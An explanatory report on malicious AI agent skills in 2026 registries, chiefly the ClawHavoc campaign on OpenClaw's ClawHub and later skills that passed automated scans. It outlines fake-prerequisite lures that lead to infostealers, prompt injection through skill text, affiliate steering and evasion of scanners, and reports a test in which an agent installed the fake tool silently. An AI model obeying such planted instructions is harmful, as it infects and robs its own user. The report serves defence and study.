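# Malicious skills in AI agent plugin registries, and the international sharing of threat intelligence about them

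## What agent skills are, and how malware is detected and reported

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, read files, browse the web and send messages for a user. People extend agents with skills, which are small packages of written instructions, often with scripts, for a particular task. Anyone can publish a skill in a public registry, an online catalogue from which users install skills. Criminals have been publishing malicious skills in these registries since January 2026. In one campaign, ClawHavoc, they put hundreds on a single registry. Security researchers call this a supply-chain attack because it reaches victims through software they chose to install.

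### Agents and OpenClaw

*The Next AI Supply Chain Risk* (Janus and Simpson, 2026) describes an agent as ordinary software, except that most of its logic is inferred. Its language model works out the steps as it goes, from the user's request, the available tools and any other text in its context, whereas a conventional program follows steps that a developer wrote in advance. Skills are part of that other text, and explain when to use a tool, how to use it and what to do with the result.

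Many of the cases from 2026 involve OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025, and it was called Clawdbot and Moltbot before it got its present name. Within six months it had more than 370,000 stars (a kind of public bookmark) on the code-hosting site GitHub. Janus and Simpson attribute much of its success to its flexibility. Other agents had a separate tool for each job, while OpenClaw relied almost entirely on one general tool that runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. To give the agent a new ability, a skill author only had to write a command. OpenClaw also checks on a schedule for work it can do while the user is away, so nobody may be watching when it acts.

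### From installation to use

Anthropic introduced skills for its Claude models in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard that December. OpenAI, Cursor and GitHub Copilot soon adopted it. Under the Agent Skills *Specification*, a skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md. The file opens with a short header that gives the skill's name and describes, in at most 1,024 characters, what the skill does and when to use it. The rest of the file is free text with no required format. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates.

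Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) works through a harmless example, a skill for filling in PDF forms. From installation to the finished form, the sequence runs like this:

1. The user installs the skill, which copies its folder onto the computer. OpenClaw puts it in the agent's workspace and picks it up at the next session.
2. At startup the agent program adds the name and description of every installed skill to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before any conversation.
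3. The user asks for help with a form. The model matches the request to the description of the PDF skill and reads the whole of SKILL.md.
4. SKILL.md mentions a second file with advice on forms. The model opens that as well, because the task calls for it.
5. The model runs a Python script from the folder, which lists the form's fields, and then carries on with the task.

Only the model has to read SKILL.md in this sequence. In the last step, the model can run the script and look only at the output, without reading the script itself. This is efficient, and it hardly matters for a PDF form, but a harmful script could also run without the user or the model having read it.

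What a running skill can do depends on the agent's own access. Snyk (2026), a security company that sells scanning tools, lists what an OpenClaw skill inherits: the command line, the user's files, passwords and keys in configuration files, email and chat accounts, and a memory that persists between sessions. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "ambient authority". In many agent programs, an installed skill has all of the agent's access, whereas a phone app needs separate permission for the camera and the address book. The skill format includes a permissions field, but it loosens control by listing tools the skill may use with approval already granted. Support for the field varies between agent programs.

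Anthropic advised users to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit any others. OpenClaw's *Skills* documentation is blunter: "Treat third-party skills as untrusted code." It also recommends using a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits damage, for risky tools and untrusted input. It is unclear whether many people follow such advice, particularly those who use agents to reduce how much they have to read.

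### Plugins and tool servers

Reports about malicious skills also mention plugins. The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, describes a plugin as a folder of skills, tool connections and other components that the program installs as one unit. OpenClaw's plugins can also include skills, which load when the user enables the plugin. A user can therefore end up with a skill they never chose.

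A tool server is a program that offers an agent tools and data through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the application the user runs is the host, and it creates one client for each server it talks to. An MCP server is always a running program that answers requests, whereas a skill is a folder of text and files that the agent reads. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead separates the two by where the code runs, with MCP code on servers that someone else administers and skill code on the user's machine with the user's privileges. This doesn't hold for every server, because the MCP documentation allows a server to be a local process, whose code runs on the user's machine much as a skill's script does.

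### The registries and their entry rules

OpenClaw runs ClawHub, the registry for its own agent, and the web company Vercel runs skills.sh, according to Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026). SkillsMP and skills.rest are community sites that crawl GitHub and index the skills they find, so an author may appear on them without having uploaded anything.

The registries all grew fast, so counts go out of date quickly. Liu and colleagues collected 73,193 skills from SkillsMP in January 2026. Chen and colleagues counted 170,226 there on 12 February, though they included historical skills as well as active ones. Janus and Simpson report that ClawHub held more than 70,000 by June.

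The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that ClawHub's only restriction on publishing was that the publisher needed a GitHub account at least one week old. Publishers otherwise needed only a SKILL.md file. Snyk noted that there was no security review and no code signing, which attaches cryptographic proof of who published a file and that nobody has altered it since.

The rules have tightened. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, an undated page of current documentation, new releases can't be found in search or installed until they pass automated security checks. Authors also can't label their skills with topics such as "verified", "trusted" or "official". Signing took longer. Koc (2026), in a paper on ClawHub's security signals from the end of May, still listed it as proposed but not yet implemented.

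### What carries over from npm and PyPI

Programmers have used open registries for years. npm distributes ready-made packages for JavaScript, PyPI does the same for Python, and attackers have long abused both. Much of the experience with these registries applies directly to skills.

The simplest attack is impersonation, in which an attacker registers a name that resembles a trusted one and waits for people to mistype or misread it. The Hacker News reported fake skills on ClawHub named "clawhubb" and "cllawhub", misspellings of the registry's own name. An attacker can also take over a respected author's account and send a harmful update to people who already trust the skill. If a registry only indexes GitHub, a skill's safety depends on the security of its author's GitHub account.

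A skill can also have hidden dependencies, which are other packages it pulls in when someone installs it. These can come from npm, PyPI and several other sources at once, and may have dependencies of their own. A skill registry therefore has the problems of those package registries as well as its own. A reviewer who reads every file in a skill's folder may still miss code that ends up on the user's machine.

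Skills create a new risk because agents follow instructions written in plain language. The harm in a skill can therefore be an English sentence, whereas in a JavaScript package it has to be somewhere in the code. Security researchers use the wider term prompt injection for text that an agent reads as material and obeys as an instruction. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind Snyk's announcement, describes an indirect form that needs no malicious skill. An attacker posts a message on a public forum, a user's legitimate skill fetches the page, and the agent treats the message as a command.

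The idea is harder to apply to a skill's own text, because the user installed SKILL.md so that the agent would follow it. Obedience alone therefore cannot be the sign of an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues count hidden or deceptive instructions that fall outside the skill's purpose. This seems the right test, but it takes judgement. "Upload the user's notes" is fine in a backup skill but alarming in a calculator, and a scanner that only looks for forbidden phrases cannot tell the two apart.

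Snyk warned that a malicious skill can alter the files where an agent keeps its long-term notes, so deleting the skill may not undo its effects.

### How defenders detect malware

The quickest check uses a file hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Identical files always have the same hash, and changing one character produces a different one. ClawHub began using hashes when it partnered with VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines and keeps the results. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub packs each skill into a ZIP archive in a uniform way, so that the same files always give the same hash, and looks the hash up in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has already analysed the archive, ClawHub gets the verdict at once. If not, it uploads the whole package for a fresh scan. A hash lookup finds only exact copies of files that have already been examined,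 so an attacker can avoid a match by adding a space to a file.

Antivirus signatures can match a file even after the attacker has slightly altered it, because each signature (unrelated to code signing) is a characteristic pattern from known malware, such as a particular run of bytes. They only work if the scanned file contains such a pattern. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes a malicious skill, "Yahoo Finance", that no antivirus engine flagged. The archive contained almost no code, and VirusTotal considers the workflow itself to be the malware. The skill's instructions directed the user to download a program from elsewhere and run it during setup. On a Mac, that program was an infostealer, which collects passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Sixteen engines recognised the infostealer when they scanned it directly.

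Hash lookups and signatures are forms of static scanning, which judges a file by its contents without running it. Broader static scanners look for suspicious features, such as code that opens password files or text encoded to hide its content. Since a skill is partly prose, some scanners now use a language model to read it. VirusTotal's Code Insight, for example, uses Google's Gemini. Liu and colleagues combined the two approaches, searching 98,380 skills for 14 suspicious patterns with a language model to help on the written instructions, and flagged 4,287. Most suspicious features also have legitimate uses. Many harmless skills, for example, read a stored key because they need it to log in to a service.

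Dynamic analysis settles some of these doubts by running the program in an isolated environment and watching what it does. Liu and colleagues ran all 4,287 candidates in sealed containers, planted fake keys in them, and recorded network traffic and file access. A fake key leaving the container was evidence of theft. This narrowed the list to 762 skills. Two of the researchers then reviewed these by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious, about one in 27 of the candidates static scanning had flagged.

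The method is slow, though. Chen and colleagues, who also ran skills in sandboxes, tested only a tenth of SkillsMP because testing all of it was infeasible. The method can also miss malicious skills. Liu and colleagues stopped each container after 60 seconds, so a skill that waits longer before doing harm could look clean, and they did not run the 94,093 skills in which the static search had found nothing. For both reasons, the figure of 157 is best read as a minimum.

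### How defenders pass on what they find

When an analyst confirms that a skill is malicious, others need indicators of compromise to search for. These are concrete traces of an attack, such as the hash of a file, the internet address of a command-and-control server (the attacker's machine that sends orders and receives stolen data), or the name of the account that published the skill. Snyk, for example, told users to remove anything from four named ClawHub accounts. Indicators differ in how long they stay useful. Chen and colleagues traced one malicious payload to 330 files in 70 code repositories, under 15 different skill names. A search for one of those names would have missed most of the copies, while a search for the payload or the server behind it would have been more likely to find them.

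Threat intelligence consists of indicators, descriptions of attack methods, and judgements about who is behind an attack. The descriptions matter a lot for skills, because an attacker can reword a paragraph of instructions in seconds and still use the same method.

Reports usually go to the registry first. In February 2026 ClawHub gave signed-in users a way to flag a skill, and it hid any skill with more than three separate reports. Hiding a skill protects people who have not installed it yet, but those who already have it need a warning from someone else.

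A computer emergency response team (CERT) issues warnings and coordinates the response to incidents. A country, a university or a company may have one. National CERTs often pass on other people's findings. For example, ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026), dated 4 February, reported that researchers had found more than 230 harmful skills on ClawHub and GitHub in the six days to 1 February.

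An ISAC, or information sharing and analysis centre, serves one sector, such as banking or health care. Its members exchange threat intelligence, including details they would not want to publish. A bank that finds a malicious skill on an employee's laptop can tell other banks what to search for without making the break-in public.

### Malicious skills, insecure skills and flaws in the agent

A warning is useful only if it is clear what kind of problem it describes, but reports about skills often treat three different kinds as one.

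A malicious skill is one built to do harm. Liu and colleagues call a skill malicious only if it behaves harmfully, such as by stealing passwords or secretly running code from elsewhere, and its design shows signs that the abuse is deliberate. One of their examples is described as an ordinary calculator but contains a script that opens a connection through which the attacker can control the computer.

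An insecure skill comes from an author who meant well but made a mistake. The most common mistake Chen and colleagues found was printing a secret key to the screen while testing. This is sloppy but often harmless in ordinary software, but an agent program feeds printed output back to the language model, so someone may then be able to get the key just by asking the agent for it. Among 17,022 skills, the researchers found 437 that leaked credentials through carelessness and 83 that were malicious.

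The agent program can have flaws regardless of which skills the user installs. GitLab's security advisory database lists one in OpenClaw's skill installer, which under some conditions could write files outside the intended folder. A malicious skill might exploit such a bug, but removing the skill would not fix it, because the fix requires a new version of OpenClaw.

Who needs to act depends on the problem. OpenClaw asks users to report malicious listings to ClawHub, security holes in a skill to its publisher, and flaws in ClawHub itself through a security advisory. If a CERT mistakes a careless author's skill for malware, it may get an honest skill taken down. If it mistakes an infostealer for a skill with a security hole, the infostealer stays online while everyone waits for its author to fix it.

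The confusion also distorts the numbers. In February 2026, Snyk published an article with "1467 Malicious Payloads" in the headline. According to the article, 1,467 of the 3,984 skills scanned had a security flaw of some kind, and Snyk had confirmed 76 as malicious. That is about 2% of the skills scanned, while the headline implies 37%. The real number of malicious skills was probably above 76, because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues did not have time to check by hand everything their detectors had flagged.

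## ClawHavoc: hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub in early 2026

ClawHavoc was a campaign on ClawHub in late January and early February 2026, named by the security company Koi. The attackers published hundreds of skills that posed as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube tools and software updaters. The "Yahoo Finance" skill that no antivirus engine flagged was one of them. Almost all the others also disguised an infostealer as a component that the user had to install first.

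### A popular agent with three names

Steinberger's agent was a hobby project that became famous within weeks. When he announced the name OpenClaw on 30 January, he wrote on the project's blog that it had drawn two million visitors in a week. OpenClaw was the agent's third name in four days. Anthropic's lawyers had objected to the original name, a pun on Claude, and users had helped come up with the second, Moltbot, in a 5 a.m. brainstorm.

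Impostors took advantage of the confusion over the project's names. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly said in The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot Moltbot* that attackers grabbed the project's old account names within hours of the first name change. The registry had also gone by the names ClawdHub and MoltHub. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a fake tool called "clawdhub1" that had nearly 100 installations and was still online after ClawHub removed an earlier version on 3 February. A user who remembered the old spelling could easily have mistaken it for the official tool.

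### Two waves of uploads

The first known malicious skill appeared on 27 January. It was presented as a tool for trading on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, and its name misspelled "trading" as "traiding". The same account, aslaep123, published two more skills on 28 January and another on 29 January. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) counts 28 malicious skills over those three days. An earlier version of the report, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw 'skill' targets crypto users on ClawHub*, listed at least 14.

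A much larger wave ran from 31 January to 2 February. One account, hightower6eu, uploaded most of the skills, 354 by OpenSourceMalware's count. Many were copies of each other, such as 28 versions of an "auto-updater", each with a different random ending to its name. The first uploads had delivered the malware in several ways, but 341 skills in this wave sent Windows users to the same download on GitHub. Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, thinks the copies were meant to get as many installations as possible before anyone noticed.

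The malicious skills were easy to spot. OpenSourceMalware's team found the first one in only a few minutes, and many had the malicious instruction in the opening paragraph of SKILL.md.

Koi disclosed the campaign on 1 February. Its researcher Oren Yomtov had his OpenClaw agent, Alex, audit every skill on the registry, then checked the findings himself. According to Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026), which is written in Alex's voice, 341 of the 2,857 skills were malicious, and 335 of those belonged to one campaign. The lures included 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 29 skills with names similar to ClawHub's.

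### The removals

Paul McCarty of OpenSourceMalware had contacted the OpenClaw team several times. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw*, Steinberger told him that he was too busy to deal with the issue. Steinberger had already complained, in a post that The Stack quotes, that people treated a free hobby project like a multi-million-dollar business. That complaint is fair, but nobody was in charge of checking a registry with thousands of skills.

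He added the reporting button, but The Hacker News notes that each user could have only 20 active reports at a time. Hiding a skill took four reports, and hiding all 354 of hightower6eu's skills at once would have required at least 71 users, so the button could deal with an occasional bad skill but not with bulk uploads.

The maintainers eventually removed skills by hand and announced this in a security advisory on 3 February. Two days later the registry had 3,498 skills left, according to *ClawHavoc* (2026), a report by Antiy CERT, the response team of a Chinese antivirus company. These still included 60 malicious skills from the account moonshine-100rze.

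Removing a skill from ClawHub did not remove it everywhere. Later in February, the security company Trend Micro examined 39 skills that promoted the same fake tool. ClawHub had taken them all down, but their code was still in the registry's public GitHub repository, and Trend Micro also found the malicious skills on SkillsMP and skills.sh. New copies kept appearing on ClawHub, often within hours of a removal. By June, after ClawHub had begun scanning uploads, Unit 42 reported that the registry had removed the early skills or marked them as malicious. The server that supplied the malware was still running more than three months after the first disclosure.

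### From the listing to the theft

Snyk's *How a Malicious Google Skill on ClawHub Tricks Users Into Installing Malware* (2026) shows how the attack worked by following a fake Google skill from the listing to the download.

The listing looked normal. It offered to connect the agent to Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and most of its SKILL.md file was the kind of instructions a real Google skill would need. Other skills in the campaign had 500 to 700 lines of documentation. Antiy CERT suspects that the attackers used AI to write this documentation, which would explain how they produced so much.

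The file listed a utility called "openclaw-core" under the heading "Prerequisites", but no such utility existed. Other skills listed "openclaw-agent" or "AuthTool", which were also fictitious, and some repeated the requirement in large warning boxes throughout the text.

The skill contained only directions to the fake utility. Windows users got a link to a ZIP archive on GitHub and the password to open it, which kept automated scanners from looking inside. Mac users got a link to a page on a text-sharing site, with a command to copy into the terminal. Both sites were well known and legitimate, so a filter that blocks disreputable addresses would probably have let them through. The text-sharing page also let the attackers switch to new malware without changing the skill, so comparing the skill with an earlier copy would not have revealed the switch.

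The command on that page fetched a program from the attackers' server and ran it. It was encoded, so a user could not easily tell what it did. In several of the other skills, the command also displayed an address that appeared to belong to Apple, but the computer never contacted that address.

On Windows, the program was a trojan that recorded keystrokes. On a Mac it was Atomic macOS Stealer, or AMOS, an infostealer that criminals rent through the messaging service Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. OpenSourceMalware first took it for a strain of another infostealer, NovaStealer, but Koi, VirusTotal, Antiy CERT and Trend Micro all identified it as AMOS. Criminals were spreading AMOS well before OpenClaw existed, often by hiding it in pirated Mac software. The ClawHavoc attackers therefore did not have to write their own malware, only find a new way to get people to install it.

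AMOS first asks for the Mac's password in a fake system prompt. In Trend Micro's test, it then collected documents, notes and the contents of the keychain, where macOS stores passwords. It can also take saved passwords and credit cards from 19 browsers, files from many cryptocurrency wallets, and Telegram and Discord messages. It uploads what it finds as an archive. AMOS can then replace the wallet programs Ledger Live and Trezor Suite with versions that contain a backdoor. Trend Micro did not see this replacement in its test, but it was able to download the altered Ledger Live.

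The version that Trend Micro tested ignored .env files, where people often keep the keys that let an agent use a paid language model. This is odd for malware spread through agent skills. It suggests that the attackers mostly wanted the same data as other thieves who target Macs, and used the agent's registry as a convenient way to reach victims.

That version also did not set itself up to survive a restart, but it could take everything in one run. Unit 42 found that some of the fake updaters added a scheduled task, which kept contacting the attackers' server even after the user had deleted the skill. Anyone who followed one of these "prerequisites" therefore has to check for leftover tasks and change every password that was on the machine.

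### Who had to be persuaded

There were three ways for the trick to succeed.

In the simplest attack, a person read the skill's page on ClawHub and installed the prerequisite listed there, without involving the agent. Security researchers call this kind of deception ClickFix, and it has been common since 2024. Attackers trick people into infecting their own computers by telling them that they must run a command to fix or set up something.

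In the version Snyk describes, the agent passes the request on to the user. When the user asks it to check their Gmail, the agent finds the Google skill, reads SKILL.md, reports that it needs "openclaw-core", and gives the user the link. Advice from the user's own assistant is probably more convincing than a stranger's web page. The user also runs the command themselves, so a sandbox around the agent doesn't help.

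The agent may also install the fake tool itself. When Trend Micro tested this with two language models, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the trick and stopped. With GPT-4o, an older model, OpenClaw either installed the tool silently or kept telling the user to install it. Trend Micro does not say how often it ran the test, and both models are now out of date, so the result is weak evidence of how often current agents would be tricked. It does show that the danger a skill poses can depend on which model the agent uses.

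The attackers still needed the user's help. The malicious program failed macOS's security check, needed the user's password, and asked for permission to control Finder, the Mac's file manager. A careful user could have stopped at any of these points, but Trend Micro points out that many OpenClaw users may already have granted the Finder permission so that their agent could work.

None of this required a software flaw. ClawHub accepted the uploads under its own rules, the agent read its instructions, and the computer ran a program that its owner had asked for. Because there is no bug to fix, defenders have to check skills before people install them, or get the agent or the user to refuse to follow the malicious instructions.

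Antiy CERT argues that technical people were more at risk than beginners, who may not know how to open a terminal. Programmers install extra components every week, often by pasting a command from a manual, so they are unlikely to question another one. This is plausible, although Antiy CERT has no data on who fell for the trick.

Six of Koi's 341 skills fell outside the main campaign, and three of those did not need a fake prerequisite. Two were working Polymarket search tools with a backdoor about 180 lines into the code. An ordinary search triggered the backdoor and gave the attacker control of the computer. The third, a weather assistant called "rankaj", read the agent's .env file and sent the contents to an outside address. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* (2026) describes a similar skill that offered to back up files but looked for private keys in the agent's workspace.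 The user only had to install and use these skills for the attack to work. They were much rarer than skills with fake prerequisites, but a cautious user had fewer chances to notice them.

### Why the counts differ

Reports on the campaign give very different numbers. Most of the difference comes from when the researchers looked and what they counted.

| Source | Date in 2026 | What it counted | Malicious |
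|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub | 341 (12%) |
| OpenSourceMalware | 27 January to 2 February | Skills from seven accounts | 386 |
| Antiy CERT | 5 February | Packages in ClawHub's historical repository, including removed ones | 1,184 |
| Bitdefender | First week of February | Skills it analysed, total not given | About 17% |
| Koi | 16 February | A registry that had grown to over 10,700 skills | 824 |

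Roughly one skill in eight on ClawHub was malicious on 1 February, according to Koi's first figure. This figure is the easiest to interpret because it covers the whole registry at one moment.

OpenSourceMalware presents its count of 386 skills as covering only the second wave, but it more likely covers both. Its breakdown by account includes four skills from aslaep123, which match the four that its timeline dates to the first wave. Adding the 28 earlier skills to the 386 would therefore count some of them twice. The count also includes at least one skill, a Tesla tool, that OpenSourceMalware marked as not malicious.

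Antiy CERT's total of 1,184 is three times as high, and nearly all of the gap comes from three accounts. It found 677 packages from hightower6eu, where OpenSourceMalware had 354. It also found 390 from sakaen736jih and the 60 from moonshine-100rze, neither of which is on OpenSourceMalware's list. Antiy CERT searched the historical repository, so it could count skills that were no longer on the registry. It may also have counted several versions of one skill separately, but it doesn't say. Most of the 1,184 had gone by 5 February, so comparing that total with the 3,498 skills left on that date would wrongly suggest that a third of the registry was malicious.

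Even this count is probably incomplete. Bitdefender lists malicious skills from the account devbd1, which is not among Antiy CERT's 12 accounts, and one of those skills also appears on Koi's list.

Bitdefender's 17% is the hardest to check, because the company does not say how many skills it analysed or how it chose them. The file paths in its examples look like those in the registry's GitHub repository. If Bitdefender worked from that repository, its sample would have included skills that ClawHub had already removed, which would help explain why its share is higher than Koi's 12%.

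Koi's later figure of 824 seems to be a running total that includes the original 341. It is under 8% of the registry on 16 February, but some of those skills were no longer available, so the share that users could install was lower. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled in two weeks, while the registry had nearly quadrupled. Koi also found about 25 new types of lure, including fake security scanners.

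Antiy CERT's 1,184 is therefore the best available figure for how many malicious packages the attackers had uploaded by 5 February, while Koi's 12% is a better estimate of the risk that a randomly chosen skill was malicious at the start of February. Neither figure is a good measure of how varied the malicious skills were. OpenSourceMalware could sort hightower6eu's skills into 13 basic templates, and two accounts accounted for 90% of Antiy CERT's total.

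It is unclear how many people were behind the accounts. AMOS alone does not link them, because anyone can rent it, but the shared server is better evidence. Koi, Antiy CERT and Trend Micro also found the same ten-letter tag in their malware samples, which suggests that one group was behind much of the campaign. Koi excluded three of the first-wave AuthTool skills from ClawHavoc because they used a different lure, but these skills probably belong with the rest because they fetched their Mac malware from the same server.

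### Victims and download counts

Much less is known about the victims. The security companies that investigated the campaign published no count of infected computers or estimate of stolen money. Bitdefender mentions hundreds of cases in corporate networks, but these are detections of OpenClaw itself, not infections.

OpenSourceMalware reported almost 7,000 downloads of Hightower6eu's skills, and Antiy CERT reported 14,285 downloads of the 60 skills from moonshine-100rze. These counts may overstate or understate how many people installed the skills, and they don't measure infections, since a person who downloaded a skill but ignored the prerequisite was safe from AMOS. Hightower6eu's total is only about 20 downloads per skill, and some of those may have been by researchers collecting samples.

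Download counts were also easy to fake. In late January, before the large wave, O'Reilly published a harmless test skill called "What Would Elon Do". The skill showed a message to anyone who ran it, and he used a script to add 4,000 downloads to its count, according to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*. ClawHub did not check for repeated downloads by the same person. The inflated count attracted developers in seven countries, who downloaded the skill before he stopped the experiment.

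ClawHub later limited how often one user's downloads could count, but Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* (2026) describes a function that let anyone raise a skill's download count without restriction. Researchers at Silverfort, a security company, used it to push a test skill for Outlook to the top of its category. The skill sent them a username and a domain name each time it ran, so they could count runs, which are a better measure of use than downloads. They recorded about 3,900 runs in six days, from more than 50 cities, though one user could account for many runs. They reported the flaw on 16 March, and ClawHub fixed it within a day.

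Silverfort also asked an OpenClaw agent to find a skill for email and calendar tasks. The agent picked the test skill and cited its top score, which the fake downloads had inflated.

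## Five malicious skills that stayed online after ClawHub began scanning

ClawHub began scanning its skills in February 2026, days after its maintainers removed the first ClawHavoc uploads by hand. Unit 42's *OpenClaw’s Skill Marketplace and the Emerging AI Supply Chain Threat* describes five malicious skills that were still available between then and May. Three led to infostealers. The other two contained no malware, but one steered people who wanted financial advice to links that earned its publisher a commission, and the other collected cryptocurrency from agents for a token launch.

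### How ClawHub screens skills

OpenClaw announced its partnership with VirusTotal on 7 February, according to Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal*. If VirusTotal doesn't recognise a skill's hash, Code Insight's language model reads the skill and any scripts that SKILL.md mentions. It then describes what the skill does, including whether it downloads and runs outside code, handles sensitive data or pushes the agent towards something unsafe.

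Under its first rules, ClawHub automatically approved skills that Code Insight classified as benign, put warnings on those classified as suspicious, and blocked downloads of those classified as malicious. It also rescanned every active skill daily in case a clean one had become malicious.

VirusTotal reported that by 2 February, Code Insight had analysed 314 skills from the account hightower6eu and found all of them malicious. That was good reason to expect ClawHub's scanning to stop another ClawHavoc.

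When OpenClaw announced the scans, it called them "not a silver bullet". It said they could miss harmful instructions in ordinary language, including carefully written prompt injections, and warned users that a clean scan did not mean a skill was safe.

ClawHub then added its own reviewer, ClawScan. It began as a version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, instructed to look for risks listed by the software-security nonprofit OWASP. ClawScan reads a skill's files but does not run them. According to an undated copy of ClawHub's *Security + Moderation*, ClawScan eventually had more influence than Code Insight, whose verdicts could no longer hide a skill on their own.

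On 1 June, OpenClaw announced that it was also working with the chip company NVIDIA. NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector, looks for hidden instructions, excessive permissions and differences between a skill's stated purpose and what it does. Its findings alone cannot block a skill. ClawScan labels each skill clean, suspicious or malicious based on these findings, results from VirusTotal and a static scanner, and the skill's origin and moderation history. Each skill also gets a Skill Card, which lists who published it, where it came from and what it can do.

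The three scanners rarely flagged the same skills, although OpenClaw had assumed they mostly would. Koc compared their results for 67,453 skills on 31 May. Of the skills with at least one flag, 82% had a flag from only one scanner, and just 468 skills had flags from all three. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills that ClawScan labelled malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 7%. SkillSpector flagged nearly half of the registry, including a third of the skills that ClawScan labelled clean.

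Koc attributes this to the scanners looking for different things. VirusTotal mainly recognises known malware in files, whereas SkillSpector warns about what a skill could do with its access. For example, SkillSpector gave a risk score of 100 to a skill that copied meeting notes to the user's computer, because the skill used the user's existing login. ClawScan labelled it clean because the skill disclosed this.

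These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, because a language model produced the final labels and Koc released no human checks of them. ClawScan labelled 206 skills malicious and 25,504 suspicious, which is 38% of the total. Warnings this common probably don't deter many people.

The mix of scanners has kept changing. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Security Audits* listed both VirusTotal and A.I.G, a scanner from the Chinese technology company Tencent, as part of an audit. The current version still lists A.I.G but no longer lists VirusTotal.

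### The verdicts on the five skills

Unit 42's study covers February to May, so it tests VirusTotal and ClawScan, not the NVIDIA arrangement. Fadilpašić (2026) reported the findings on 25 June in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*.

| Skill | What it offered | What Unit 42 found | ClawHub's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI TradingView Assistant for macOS | Help setting up a trading assistant | Infostealer | Pass |
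| AI Indicators for TradingView Setup Assistant | Help setting up trading indicators | Infostealer | None, or Review |
| OmniCog | Access to Reddit, Steam, Spotify and other accounts | Infostealer | VirusTotal: Pass; ClawScan: Pass, or still in review |
| MoneyRadar | Comparison of financial products | Affiliate links | ClawScan: Pass |
| let's send it | Token launches for agents and people | Pooling of cryptocurrency for the operator's profit | VirusTotal: Benign; ClawScan: Suspicious |

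Where the table gives two alternatives, Unit 42's text and its screenshots disagree.

Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so the five cases can't show how often the scans failed. Its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells protection against such skills. Palo Alto Networks' products now include one from Koi, the company that named ClawHavoc, so Unit 42 and Koi are no longer independent sources.

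### Three skills that led to infostealers

One account published both TradingView skills on 17 May. They posed as assistants for TradingView, a website for market charts. As in ClawHavoc, the skills wouldn't work until the user or agent had followed instructions on an outside page. Those instructions led to a command that downloaded a Mac infostealer called "cluw".

The skills looked cautious. The ClawHub listing for *AI TradingView Assistant for macOS* describes the skill as educational, says it does not give financial advice, and reminds users to review the instructions. ClawScan's review of the skill calls its guidance mostly safety-oriented. But the review also notes that the skill sends users to an unreviewed page where they may run terminal commands, and it advises users to check any command carefully.

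That review is undated, so ClawScan may have produced it after the skill had passed. If it accompanied the Pass verdict, ClawScan had found the suspicious step and rated it acceptable. This would be an understandable mistake, because legitimate software often has similar setup instructions. The harmful command was on the outside page, so a scanner that read only the skill's files could not have detected it. But in February, Code Insight had identified hundreds of skills with this kind of setup step without needing proof of what the step led to.

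The third skill, OmniCog, was so large that many scanners would have skipped the file that contained the malicious command. The software company JFrog had publicly disclosed it in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.

ClawHub's *OmniCog* (2026) shows a VirusTotal verdict of "Pass", dated 12 May, although the text below it describes the skill as suspicious. The text cites an undeclared software package and the large number of account keys the skill requires, but doesn't mention the malware. If Code Insight's opinions were already advisory, that would explain why the skill still passed.

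OmniCog should have been the easiest of the five to stop, because JFrog had already investigated it and ClawHub only needed to act on JFrog's report. Unit 42 doesn't say whether JFrog had sent ClawHub the report, or whether anyone there had read it.

### The server from the first wave

OmniCog fetched AMOS from the ClawHavoc server, which was still running more than three months after security companies published its address in February. Unit 42 writes that the server was still receiving "new skill deliveries", which suggests that attackers were still publishing skills that used it. The evidence for this is limited, because only OmniCog among the five contacted the server, and Unit 42 describes OmniCog as part of the early wave. The report's list of indicators includes four other skills, but doesn't explain what they did.

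ClawHub couldn't shut down someone else's server, but it could have searched its skills for the published address, including in encoded text. This search would probably have caught OmniCog if it had covered the whole package. It would have missed the TradingView skills, which kept the old lure but used a different server and different malware. A description of the lure would have been more useful against them than any address from February.

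### Financial advice that paid the publisher

MoneyRadar offered comparisons of banks, brokerages, cryptocurrency exchanges and money-transfer services for people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before answering a question, the agent had to download a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website. Each product had a referral link, which could earn the publisher a commission if the user signed up. The skill's instructions required the agent to use these links every time.

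The publisher could change the agent's recommendations at any time by editing the list. Unit 42 calls this runtime affiliate injection. Affiliate injection usually involves tampering with a link that a person was already going to click. MoneyRadar also supplied the recommendation, which the user received as advice from their own assistant.

ClawScan gave the skill a Pass. Its assessment in ClawHub's *MoneyRadar* (2026), dated 1 May, quotes the instruction about referral links, describes the behaviour as "disclosed and aligned with a referral-offer skill", and suggests that users compare alternatives.

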